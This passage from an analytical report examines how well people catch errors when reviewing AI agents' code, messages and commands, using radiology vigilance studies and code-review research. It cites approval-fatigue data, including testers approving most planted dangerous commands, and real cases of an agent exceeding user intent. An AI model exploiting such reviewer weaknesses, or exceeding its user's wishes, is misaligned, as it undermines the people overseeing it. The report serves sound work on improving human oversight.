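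Their detection rates are probably too high, because they counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, which leaves out cancers that both overlooked. The order of the cases may also have affected the results. Backmann and colleagues suspect that co-workers sometimes alerted a radiologist to a worrying mammogram, and the radiologist then read it first. When a radiologist read only one case between breaks, it was a cancer 48 times in a thousand, compared with about 4 in a thousand overall. They therefore left the first three positions out of their estimates, but they couldn't check the rest against a reversed order, as the English study could.

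The English and Norwegian results differ less than they seem to. In Norway, the number of cancers found fell by a tenth between the 10th and the 200th position, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings, a drop well within the range consistent with the English data. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading*, found a similar pattern in the United States, where 15 radiologists read 121,652 screening examinations. False alarms fell early in a batch and reading got faster, but the detection rate did not change significantly.

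Expert readers' detection sometimes declines during a session. An earlier paper, *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014), reanalysed six laboratory studies. In one test, participants searched 100 chest CT scans for small growths, and their detection rate fell by 41 percentage points during the session. The scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, whereas mammogram readers can look for as long as they need. The detection rate fell by 8 points on 100 ordinary chest X-rays and rose by 15 points on a set of 27 mammograms. The largest fall came where readers had the least control over their time, but the studies differed in too many ways to prove that pace was responsible.

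### Watching an agent and reading its work

None of these studies involved people checking AI output, so we can only infer how they apply to AI oversight. Pace and permanence seem the most useful guides.

| Kind of review | Who sets the pace | Can the reviewer look again? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an agent act in real time | The agent | Only if there is a recording | Mackworth's clock |
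| Approving an agent's commands | The agent chooses when to ask, the reviewer when to answer | Until they answer | In between |
| Checking drafted patient messages | The reviewer, often under time pressure | Yes | Mammograms, if there is enough time |
| Reading finished code | The reviewer | Yes | Mammograms |

Someone watching an agent fill in web forms has to notice a wrong entry before the agent moves on. This task resembles the clock in the ways that seem to matter most, so a ten-minute study could overestimate how many wrong entries the same person would catch in the second hour. In the three laboratories with about 30 signals an hour, detection fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. A recording that the overseer can pause and replay would make the job more like reading finished work.

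Approving an agent's commands is harder to classify. The agent waits for an answer to each request, but it can send requests in quick succession. Detection may also decline over successive prompts for reasons other than the passing of time.

Finished code and drafted messages stay on the screen until the reviewer is done, as a mammogram does. The 36 seconds a primary care physician spends on each message matches the median time for a mammogram, although a message may need more reading. If the comparison holds, the length of the session should matter much less than the conditions of the test. In Norway, the detection rate fell by less than 3 points between the 10th and the 150th case, while the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had a miss rate 18 points higher for the same cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

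The comparison could fail, however, because the English experts searched each image themselves, without a machine's answer. Sharpe and colleagues argue that AI turns experts' active search into passive oversight of an algorithm's output, even in radiology. A programmer who skims an agent's code for anything that looks wrong may be closer to a passive monitor than to a mammogram reader, even with no time limit. The English experts also look for one disease and read thousands of cases a year, whereas mistakes in code can take almost any form.

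The mammogram studies also suggest that people may be unusually suspicious at the start, which is another problem for short experiments. In the American data, Abbey and colleagues found that radiologists wrongly flagged 11.5% of healthy women at the first examination in a batch and 9.4% after three, adjusting for differences in the cases and the time of day. Many experiments on AI review use ten items or fewer. If programmers and physicians become less suspicious in the same way, such experiments would overstate how often these reviewers raise false alarms at work, and might somewhat overstate how many errors they catch.

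## How do output length and the number of items change detection?

Experiments on AI review tend to use few, short items. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how people review code labeled as AI-generated, the files averaged 77 lines. Researchers often keep the material short on purpose. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested ways to display a model's reasoning to the people checking it. The researchers limited the test to ten questions and 20 to 30 minutes because attention and accuracy tend to fall in longer checking sessions. Nine of the ten answers were wrong.

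At work, by contrast, a developer may have to review an 800-line change, or approve a hundred commands in a day.

### Four times the code in the same five minutes

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a reviewer takes an average of five minutes to find an error in 200 lines of code. By the exponential formula used earlier for checking time, five minutes of reading catches 63% of errors. If search time grows in proportion to length, the average for 800 lines is 20 minutes, and five minutes of reading catches only

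1 − e^(−5/20) = 22%

| Lines of code | Average time to find an error | Errors caught in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 minutes | 86% |
| 200 | 5 minutes | 63% |
| 400 | 10 minutes | 39% |
| 800 | 20 minutes | 22% |

A study that used 200-line changes would overestimate detection in 800-line changes almost threefold, unless reviewers at work took four times as long.

Search time may grow more slowly than length when an experienced reviewer can skim routine lines and go straight to the risky ones. It grows faster than length when the error lies in how two distant parts fit together, because the number of pairs of parts rises with the square of the length. Reviewers can't find some errors by reading only the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Pascarella and colleagues in which reviewers needed to know about the code that a change would connect to. It also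 cites work by Thongtanunam and colleagues, who found more defects after release in modules where a larger share of the reviewers were inexperienced.

By the earlier calculation of how long checking is worthwhile, reviewers should catch about the same share of errors in a longer output. Quadrupling the length quadruples the search time, which raises the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.85% to 3.4%. But it also roughly quadruples the chance that the output contains an error. If 2% of 200-line changes are wrong, about 8% of 800-line changes will be. The best checking time then rises from about 4 minutes to 17, and the detection rate stays at about 58%. So if detection falls with length, the likely reason is that reviewers lacked the time or patience to check for proportionally longer.

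A reviewer who runs out of time may leave part of the output unread, which can mislead anyone who uses signal detection theory to diagnose the problem. The reviewer from the first example flags 70% of wrong items and 5% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.17 and a criterion (c) of 0.56. If they read only half of the items but judge those exactly as before, they flag 35% of all the wrong items and 2.5% of all the correct ones. Their d′ falls to 1.57 and their c rises to 1.17, so they appear less skilled and more reluctant to object. Training wouldn't help them catch errors in the items they didn't have time to read.

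### Large changes in real projects

Software engineers have long advised each other to keep code changes small. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, as well as a developer whose own limit was 50. It also cites a study by Baum and colleagues that found reviewing more effective on smaller changes.

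Some of the best-known limits on code review have weak support. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which comes from a vendor of code-review software, recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most, at under 500 lines an hour. It bases the size limit on the finding that reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines in large changes. But nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. A 1,000-line change that renames something throughout a program probably contains fewer errors per line than a 50-line change to a payment calculation, so reviewers would find fewer per line even if they read both equally well.

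Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used a better measure, the share of defects that a review removed. They analysed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, whose developers had reviewed their own work under a method called the Personal Software Process. Review pace affected this share even after they adjusted for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

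At that pace, an 800-line change takes four hours. The developers were also reviewing programs they had written, while someone reviewing an agent's code first has to work out what it does. Developers chose their own pace, so part of the association could come from differences that Kemerer and Paulk didn't measure, such as how much a developer cared about a particular program.

The largest study of the effect of size is *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects, each changing at least two files. Every additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a review comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, if 30% of the files in a five-file change got a comment, about 10% would in a 20-file change. Reviewers would comment on an average of 1.5 files in the small change and 2 in the large one, although the large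 one has 15 more files.

Comments are only a rough guide to attention, so Rahman and colleagues also looked for errors that reviewers missed. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files at the top of the list were buggy, as were 61.5% of those in 30th place. The share of buggy files did not rise or fall steadily with the number of files in a change. It was above 60% in changes of two or three files, 35% in changes of ten, and above 59% in changes of 20 or more.

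The measure of bugs is too loose for these figures to show that large changes aren't to blame. It covers only files that someone changed again, and it counts a later change as a bug fix if the developer's description includes words such as "fix" or "error". The bug could have been years old and unrelated to the change that the reviewers saw. More than half of all the files counted as buggy, which suggests that many were counted wrongly. The comparison by position is also affected by the size of the change, because only a very large change has a file in 30th place.

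According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies disagree about whether programming agents write larger changes than people do. Many of these studies use the same dataset, but their results differ because they select different agents and projects. The number of changes is less uncertain. OpenAI's Codex agent opened more than 400,000 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release.

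Software that reviews code also does worse on large changes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a test of five language models on 150 samples. Their F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 15 times lower on large changes than on small ones. This is limited evidence about people, because language models have their own difficulties with long inputs. But models don't get tired or bored, so their poor results suggest that large changes are harder to review for reasons other than fatigue. An organisation that plans to send its longest changes to an AI reviewer because it thinks people can't cope with them should test the AI on long changes first.

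### The last file in the list

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that randomized where the errors appeared. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a code change as they normally would. The change consisted of five files of 44 to 63 lines each, about 250 lines in all. The researchers planted defects in two of the files without telling the participants.

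One defect denied a discount to a group of eligible customers. The other, a missing instruction, caused the wrong shipping price for British addresses. For some participants, the discount defect was in the first file and the shipping defect in the last. For the others, the researchers swapped the two files.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
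| Shipping price | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Fregnan and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for the discount defect but not for the shipping defect. They report the discount result as 64% lower odds, which sounds larger than the actual drop in detection, from 61% to 36%. The shipping result was in the same direction, and the difference between the two may be due to chance. Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so the two results can be combined. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time.

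Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought that a file's position hadn't affected whether they found the defects, so reviewers may not notice that they are giving later files less attention.

The gap of 17 percentage points appeared in a change of only about 250 lines. Fregnan and colleagues thought a longer change might show a stronger effect, but they used five files because they feared that people would abandon a longer review. They could use the results of 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment. They excluded anyone who didn't finish, and anyone who spent under ten minutes and left no remarks. Some of those excluded were probably just curious, but others may have been reviewers who give up on long changes and who might have approved the code at work.

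The participants had as much time as they wanted, so people can miss more of the late errors even without a deadline. The experiment can't show whether their attention faded or they felt they had done enough. Either way, a study that tests people on single short functions will overestimate how often they catch errors deep inside a long change, because an error in a short function is, in effect, always in the first file.

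### Answers that are too short to check

A longer answer can help the reviewer when the AI's output is prose. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people from various professions to judge 15 answers that ChatGPT had given to reasoning questions. Each answer contained analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the analysis. They sorted the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

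| Length | Wrong answers caught (95% confidence interval) | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2%) | 28.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3%) | 18.9% |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1%) | 20.5% |

Participants rejected correct short answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. This may be because a short answer offers little analysis to compare with its conclusion. A medium-length answer contains enough analysis to reveal a contradiction, but the contradiction may be harder to spot in a long one.

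The evidence for this pattern is weak. The confidence intervals overlap, and each question came with only one answer. The seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, so each group had only two or three on average, and one difficult question could account for much of the difference. The "long" answers were also no longer than a paragraph. Still, Friedman and colleagues give a reason to doubt that shortening an AI's output always makes it easier to check, because the reviewer may have to redo any working that was cut.

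### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

The commands that an agent asks a person to approve are very short, often a single line, and the burden comes from their number. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue". Hospitals have a similar problem called alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many computer warnings begin to dismiss them without reading them.

The main evidence from AI oversight is Anthropic's August 2026 test, whose 1,053 testers didn't know which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

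The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%, and Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

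The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of the ones it missed, so adding human approval to the check would have helped very little. Requiring both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. That small gain would depend on people being just as careful when they knew that software was checking too.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fifty prompts is well within a normal working day. It seems that a study that tested people only on their first few prompts would have overestimated their later detection rate more than threefold.

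That comparison is weaker than it looks because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it late were different people from those who saw it early. People who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click quickly. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and block 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hasty and block 5%. An early group with this mix would block 17%. If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the late group would block 5%. These match Anthropic's figures, although no tester in the example became less vigilant. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, or how many testers reached 50 prompts, so it's impossible to tell how much of the decline comes from differences between the groups.

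If individuals did become less vigilant, tiredness is only one possible reason. The long run of harmless commands may also have produced a prevalence effect, which would apply to an experienced user from the first prompt of the day.

Because the false-alarm rate is missing here too, the decline in blocking could reflect lower sensitivity (d′), a stricter criterion for refusing commands, or both. Suppose that testers refused 3% of harmless commands at the start, which is how often Claude Code users refuse commands in general. With 17% of dangerous commands blocked, their d′ would be 0.93. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands later, while blocking 5% of dangerous ones, their d′ would have fallen to 0.24, and they would barely have been telling the two apart. But if they refused only 0.5% of harmless commands by then, their d′ would still be 0.93, and the whole decline would come from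 a stricter criterion.

Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and a low human score supports that argument. The testers had none of their own work at risk, which probably lowered their score, but it's hard to believe that this explains all 910 approvals of a clearly dangerous command.

In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic concluded that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The test with 1,053 people suggests that few users are that careful.

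Anthropic also analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

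Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A plan takes longer to read than a command, so length alone evidently doesn't stop people from objecting. The difference in rejection rates also makes it unlikely that users simply agree to whatever the agent suggests.

It doesn't prove that they neglect the commands, though. When people reject a plan, they are often asking for something different, whereas they usually have little reason to object to a command that lists files. Plans presumably also appear less often, and at a natural pause, while permission prompts interrupt whatever the user was doing.

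Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning some or all of them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off all permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts off. An experiment that counts responses to prompts leaves out these sessions. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users caught 13.6% of those they were asked about, they would catch about 10% overall.

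### Reading twice as fast

When reviewers get more items in the same working day, they have less time for each one. Under the exponential formula, a reviewer who catches 63% of errors at their usual pace would catch 39% at twice the pace. Because they would also be reviewing twice as many items, they would miss 3.3 times as many errors each day.

In a small experiment, five radiologists at a teaching hospital each read 12 randomly assigned CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at double speed. They made a major miss in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. Because the experimenter set the speed, the scans or the radiologists' habits are unlikely to explain the difference, but with five readers the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment also tested sudden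 hurry, and people who work fast every day may have learned which parts they can safely skip.

Studies of radiologists' normal work cover many more scans, but the hospital or the radiologist sets the workload. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,191 scans of the large bowel that seven specialists had checked for cancer and for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In 12.3% of patients whose scan was the first of its kind a specialist read that day, the specialist found a growth that doctors later confirmed. The rate was 7.6% from the fifth scan onwards. If growths were equally common throughout the day, a specialist who caught 90% of them on the first scan would catch about 56% from the fifth onwards.

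That is a far steeper decline than in mammography, where English experts' detection didn't change significantly over 200 cases. The length of the items may be part of the reason. A mammogram takes about half a minute to read, while a normal bowel scan took these specialists an average of 30 minutes. They had to move through the whole bowel on screen, which makes it much easier to leave part of the scan unexamined.

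The follow-up test results fit that explanation. The specialists referred fewer patients for further tests as the day went on, yet about 90% of the tested patients had a growth, whether their scan came early or late. If the specialists had only become stricter, this share should have risen, because they would have dropped their most doubtful findings first. Skipping parts of the scan would reduce real findings and false alarms in proportion, leaving the share unchanged. This is only a hint, because about a third of the referred patients have no recorded follow-up test.

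Hurry doesn't seem to fully explain the drop in detection. Detection fell at both hospitals in the study, but the specialists sped up during the day at only one of them. At the other, time spent on normal scans stayed the same. Obaro and colleagues suggest at least 20 minutes per scan and no more than four in a row without a break.

The study has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts. First scans come from every working day but fifth scans only from busy days, when patients may have been healthier. Staff may also have put urgent cases first, although both hospitals normally worked in date order.

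### Busy shifts and the errors made on them

Studies of workload often compare shifts on which a radiologist made an error with shifts on which they didn't. In one by Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues, covered in Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*, radiologists read an average of 47 scans on shifts with an error and 34 on shifts without one. In a Dutch study by Kasalak and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, radiologists worked 21% harder on days when they made an error.

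Both results arise partly because someone who reads more scans has more chances to make an error. Suppose half of all shifts have 20 scans and half have 50, and the risk is always one error in 1,000 scans. Errors then occur on 50-scan shifts two and a half times as often as on 20-scan ones. The average is about 35 scans for error-free shifts and 41 for shifts with an error, even though being busy has no effect on accuracy. If the number of scans per shift varied somewhat more than this, with a standard deviation of about 21, this effect could explain the entire gap between 34 and 47.

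Dividing errors by the number of scans avoids the problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, studied the error rate at a large American hospital and concluded there is a case for limiting how much radiologists read in a shift. This is better evidence that busy shifts make radiologists less accurate, but hospitals may be busiest when patients are sickest or staff are away, either of which could raise the error rate.

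An effect can even reverse direction when nobody controls the workload. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes a comparison of 564 brain and spine examinations that contained errors with a control group. Errors were more common on busy shifts, but also when the radiologist had spent longer on the scan. Difficult scans probably take longer and also produce more mistakes, so the second finding doesn't show that faster reading would reduce errors. If radiologists speed up on easy scans, fast reading will look safer than it is. This may be why speed seemed less important than other human and technical factors in a two-year London study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

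Records of AI review have the same problem. Developers choose which changes to approve quickly, and they are likely to choose the simple ones. A company might therefore find that its developers catch as many errors in the changes they approve within a minute as in those they study for an hour, and decide that a minute is enough. If an AI agent then doubles the number of changes, the developers will have to rush some difficult ones too, and the company can't tell from its records how many errors they will miss when they do.

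## When do studies underestimate reviewers?

Frequent errors, short files and advance warning probably make reviewers look better in a study than they are at work. But studies can also take away things that help reviewers, such as familiar tools, colleagues and a reason to care about the outcome. Radiology has the best evidence on this, because researchers have compared how radiologists judge the same images at work and in a study.

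### Better in the clinic

The best-known comparison is *The "laboratory" effect* by Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), from the group that had earlier tested radiologists at different levels of prevalence. Nine radiologists who each read more than 3,000 mammograms a year judged up to 300 in a laboratory, in sessions of 20 to 60. They had already read some of these in the clinic, and the rest were a common set that none of them had seen.

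*Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which about a quarter of the cases were abnormal. The radiologists knew that the set contained more cancers than usual, but not how many more. The researchers asked them to judge each case as they would in screening, then compared these judgements with the original decisions about whether to recall each woman.

On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), with a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms. Improvement on both measures implies higher sensitivity (d′) in the clinic, because a change in criterion would reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic.

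The result is striking because the design should have favoured the laboratory. Cancers were common there, and the radiologists might have remembered some of their own cases. Memory probably made little difference, though. Boone and colleagues describe a study by Hardesty and colleagues in which eight radiologists reread mammograms from 14 to 36 months earlier. Only one radiologist recognised a mammogram, and misread it.

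Boone and colleagues found two other studies that compared laboratory readings with clinical ones, and in both, readers also did better in the clinic. Rutter and Taplin studied 27 mammogram readers. Meining and colleagues studied two specialists who used ultrasound to assess cancers of the oesophagus and pancreas. These specialists did significantly better in the laboratory when they had the patient's clinical information, so the lack of it explained at least part of their disadvantage there.

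Missing tools may also explain some of the gap in the mammogram studies. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection only in the clinic, and that Rutter and Taplin's radiologists could use ultrasound and magnified views for their clinical readings. An experiment that withholds reviewers' usual tools underestimates how well they perform, but that doesn't mean people are naturally worse in laboratories.

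### How the choice of cases can decide the result

Any comparison with old clinical decisions has another problem, which is that those decisions can affect which cases end up in the test. Suppose that half of all cancers are easy and a reader catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and the same reader catches 65%. The reader's overall detection rate is 80%, and it never changes. The researchers now give the reader some old cases again:

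| Cancers chosen for the test | Caught in the clinic | Caught on rereading |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 80% | 80% |
| Only cancers the reader caught | 100% | 83% |
| Equal numbers caught and missed | 50% | 76% |

The reader seems to do much worse in the laboratory in the second row and much better in the third. Both differences come entirely from the choice of cases, because each decision depends partly on luck that doesn't carry over to a rereading.

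A clinic often learns about a cancer because someone recalled the patient. If Gur's set consisted mainly of such cancers, the selection inflated the radiologists' performance in the clinic. It would also have made their clinical scores more alike, since people who all score close to 100% can't differ much. Comparing performance on a common set of cases wouldn't remove the bias, because the clinical decisions on those cases also came before the selection. The finding that people do better in the clinic is therefore less secure than one would conclude from its p-value.

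A later comparison by Soh and colleagues had the opposite bias. They gave ten expert readers in New South Wales, Australia, 200 mammograms each from the reader's own past work. Each set was meant to include 10 cancers the reader had caught, 10 they had missed, and mammograms of 20 healthy women they had wrongly recalled and 160 they had correctly cleared. This mix fixes the clinical detection rate at 50%, as in the third row of the table. Five sets had fewer than ten missed cancers, so their clinical rates were somewhat higher.

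The readers tended to do better on the test than they had in the clinic. In 15 comparisons of individual readers, overall accuracy improved significantly in four and worsened significantly in none. Detection rates also tended to rise, though not significantly, while false alarms changed little. Soh and colleagues warn that tests may inflate detection rates, but this design would raise them even if readers behaved identically in both settings.

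Their results on consistency are more useful. Agreement between readers' test decisions and their clinical ones was about 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When five other readers judged one set twice under identical conditions, their agreement with their own earlier decisions was 0.77. A radiologist's decision on a borderline case varies from day to day, and moving to a test added only a little to that variation.

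### Old decisions and hidden cancers

Evans and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Gur's group when they found that radiologists missed more hidden cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. The three studies differed in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Gur and colleagues | Soh and colleagues | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision used | The original one | The reader's own original one | A new one, on a case slipped into routine work |
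| Choice of cases | From past clinical readings, with extra abnormal cases | By whether the reader had been right | By a study radiologist, before the clinical decisions |
| Abnormal cases in the test | About 25% | About 10% | 50% |
| Tools missing from the test | Computer-aided detection | Earlier mammograms, for half the readers | None reported |
| Setting with better detection | Clinic | Test, but not significantly | Laboratory |

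The timing of the clinical decision matters most. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists made their clinical decisions after the researchers had chosen the cases, so luck in those decisions couldn't affect which cases were chosen. Some of the hidden cases were mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal one or two years before the diagnosis, though a cancer was visible in retrospect. Choosing these cases didn't favor either setting. The study is therefore a better guide than Gur's to how detection differs between a test and real work.

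The higher prevalence in the laboratory part of the study would also have increased the gap. Boone and colleagues report an experiment by Egglin and Feinstein in which six radiologists caught 60% of blood clots in the lungs when 20% of the scans contained one, and 75% when 60% of the scans did. A laboratory set with 25% abnormal cases may raise detection less than one with 50%, which would make the benefit of the clinic's better tools easier to see.

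Both groups could be right about different quantities. Suppose a reviewer in a study has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0, so they catch 84% of errors and raise false alarms on 16% of correct items. At work, better tools raise their d′ to 2.4, but errors are rare and c rises to 0.5. They now catch 76% of errors and raise false alarms on 4% of correct items. The study therefore underestimates the reviewer's sensitivity at work and overestimates their detection rate.

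### Do people who score well on a test do well at work?

A test can give the wrong detection rate and still show which reviewers are better. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the test scores of 83 American radiologists with their clinical records. Each radiologist took one of four tests of 109 mammograms, and 48 took a fifth test about two years later. Each test contained either 15 or 30 cancers, and some had more cancers that were hard to see.

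The researchers measured the correlation between the ranking on the test and the ranking at work, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the tests with few cancers, many of them hard to see, the correlation was 0.46 for detection (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69) and below 0.3 for false alarms. On the tests with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero.

A test can measure the right thing and still correlate weakly with performance at work. The radiologists who had enough cancers in their clinical records to analyse averaged only 26 each, so their detection rates at work were also imprecise. Suppose radiologists' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and their order is exactly the same in both settings. With 26 cancers at work and 15 on the test, chance alone would reduce the expected correlation to about 0.3.

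This kind of chance doesn't explain why the tests with more cancers did worse, because 30 cancers should give a more precise score than 15. Miglioretti and colleagues say it is unclear why lower prevalence would help. Prevalence may change how people read, so that a test with few cancers captures something closer to their working behaviour. But the evidence is thin. When the researchers counted only cancers, one of the 30-cancer tests gave a correlation of 0.38 among 11 radiologists and the other gave −0.51 among 15, so we can't infer much about prevalence from their near-zero average.

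Smaller studies differ on which test scores correlate with performance in the clinic. Rutter and Taplin found a correlation of 0.41 for correctly clearing healthy women but no clear relation for detecting cancers. Scott and colleagues found correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 for several measures among 39 British mammogram readers.

The largest comparison, *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen, James and Jenkins, 2020), is more encouraging. It covered 452 readers in England's screening programme, who regularly take a test called PERFORMS. At work, readers with unusually poor test scores found 7.2 cancers per thousand women, about 9% fewer than the 7.9 found by the others. That difference is enough to make the test useful for deciding who needs training, but it doesn't make the score a good estimate of an individual reader's detection rate at work.

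The American data also show how hard cases can make reviewers look worse than they are. The radiologists caught an average of 87% of cancers in everyday practice but only 72% to 83% across the tests. The radiologists who first read the test mammograms in the clinic, mostly different people, had caught 73% to 83% of the same cancers. So the test setting seems to have made little difference to detection, and the test scores were probably lower because the cancers were harder to spot.

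AI studies have the same problem whenever researchers choose the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some hidden defects were far harder to catch than others. A study using only the hardest ones would find a very low detection rate, which would underestimate how often reviewers catch errors in practice if most of the AI's real errors were easier to spot.

### No consequences for mistakes

Boone and colleagues suggest that people may do worse in laboratories because they know their decisions won't affect a patient. They found no research that tested this. Low stakes could reduce reviewers' effort and therefore their sensitivity. Low stakes also remove the consequences of false alarms, which could make people flag more and raise their detection rate.

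Some evidence supports the second effect. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) had five experienced radiologists read 200 mammograms, of which 20 were abnormal. The radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the cases. Even at 18.5%, a radiologist must have recalled at least 17 of the 180 healthy women. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues suggest that the recall rates were high partly because the radiologists knew their decisions would affect no patient. By contrast, Australian screening guidelines recommend recalling no more than 10% of women at a first examination and 5% at later ones, according to Soh and colleagues.

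Similarly, a programmer can reject an agent's code in an experiment without consequence, but at work, rejecting it may delay a release or mean an afternoon of repairs. Approving bad code can also cause problems at work, so the net effect on vigilance depends on which consequence the programmer expects to bear. The experiments with programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* and by Kaufman and Murali didn't compare people with more and less at stake, so they can't show whether higher stakes make programmers more or less vigilant.

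Fixed payments may reduce effort further. Someone who receives $12 for a one-hour study doubles their hourly pay by finishing in half an hour.

### Inexperienced people and missing help

Studies that use students or beginners in place of professionals will probably underestimate detection. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists with up to ten years' experience had a detection rate of 72%, compared with 53% for trainees, though the groups were small and the confidence intervals overlapped considerably. Advanced programmers also did much better than beginners in *Looks Fine to Me*, but those groups were small too.

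Expertise doesn't always raise the detection rate. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* covers 28 radiologists, seven of whom didn't routinely read mammograms. Those seven caught 84% of cancers and the others caught 85%, but the seven wrongly flagged 44% of healthy women, compared with 34% for the routine readers. Their ability to tell the two groups of women apart (d′) was therefore lower, at about 1.2 compared with 1.4. Researchers who counted only the cancers caught would have concluded that routine practice made no difference.

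Even experts may be at a disadvantage with unfamiliar material. A developer at work usually knows what a program is for and which parts break easily, and can ask whoever wrote the neighbouring code. A study participant seeing a function for the first time has neither that knowledge nor anyone to ask.

How much missing information matters depends on the task. It made a clear difference to Meining's ultrasound specialists. In mammography, *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that access to a woman's earlier images did not significantly change detection of most types of abnormality, but improved accuracy for one, distortions in the structure of the breast. That part of the study had only eight readers, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

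Where reviewers take a test seems to matter little. Soh and colleagues had five readers take the same test at their usual workplace and in a laboratory, and found no significant difference in their confidence ratings. *Radiologist Self-training* also found no significant overall difference between 325 test readings at workshops and 237 at workplaces. Moving an experiment on AI review into participants' own offices may therefore achieve little if they still know they are being tested and lack their usual information.

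Participants may also be tired before they begin. Boone and colleagues note that radiologists often do research readings at unsocial hours to avoid interfering with their normal duties. But participants usually face fewer interruptions in a study than at work. When one group of five radiologists began reading screening mammograms in uninterrupted batches, their recall rate fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, and the cancers they found did not change significantly.

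### Too little time to learn

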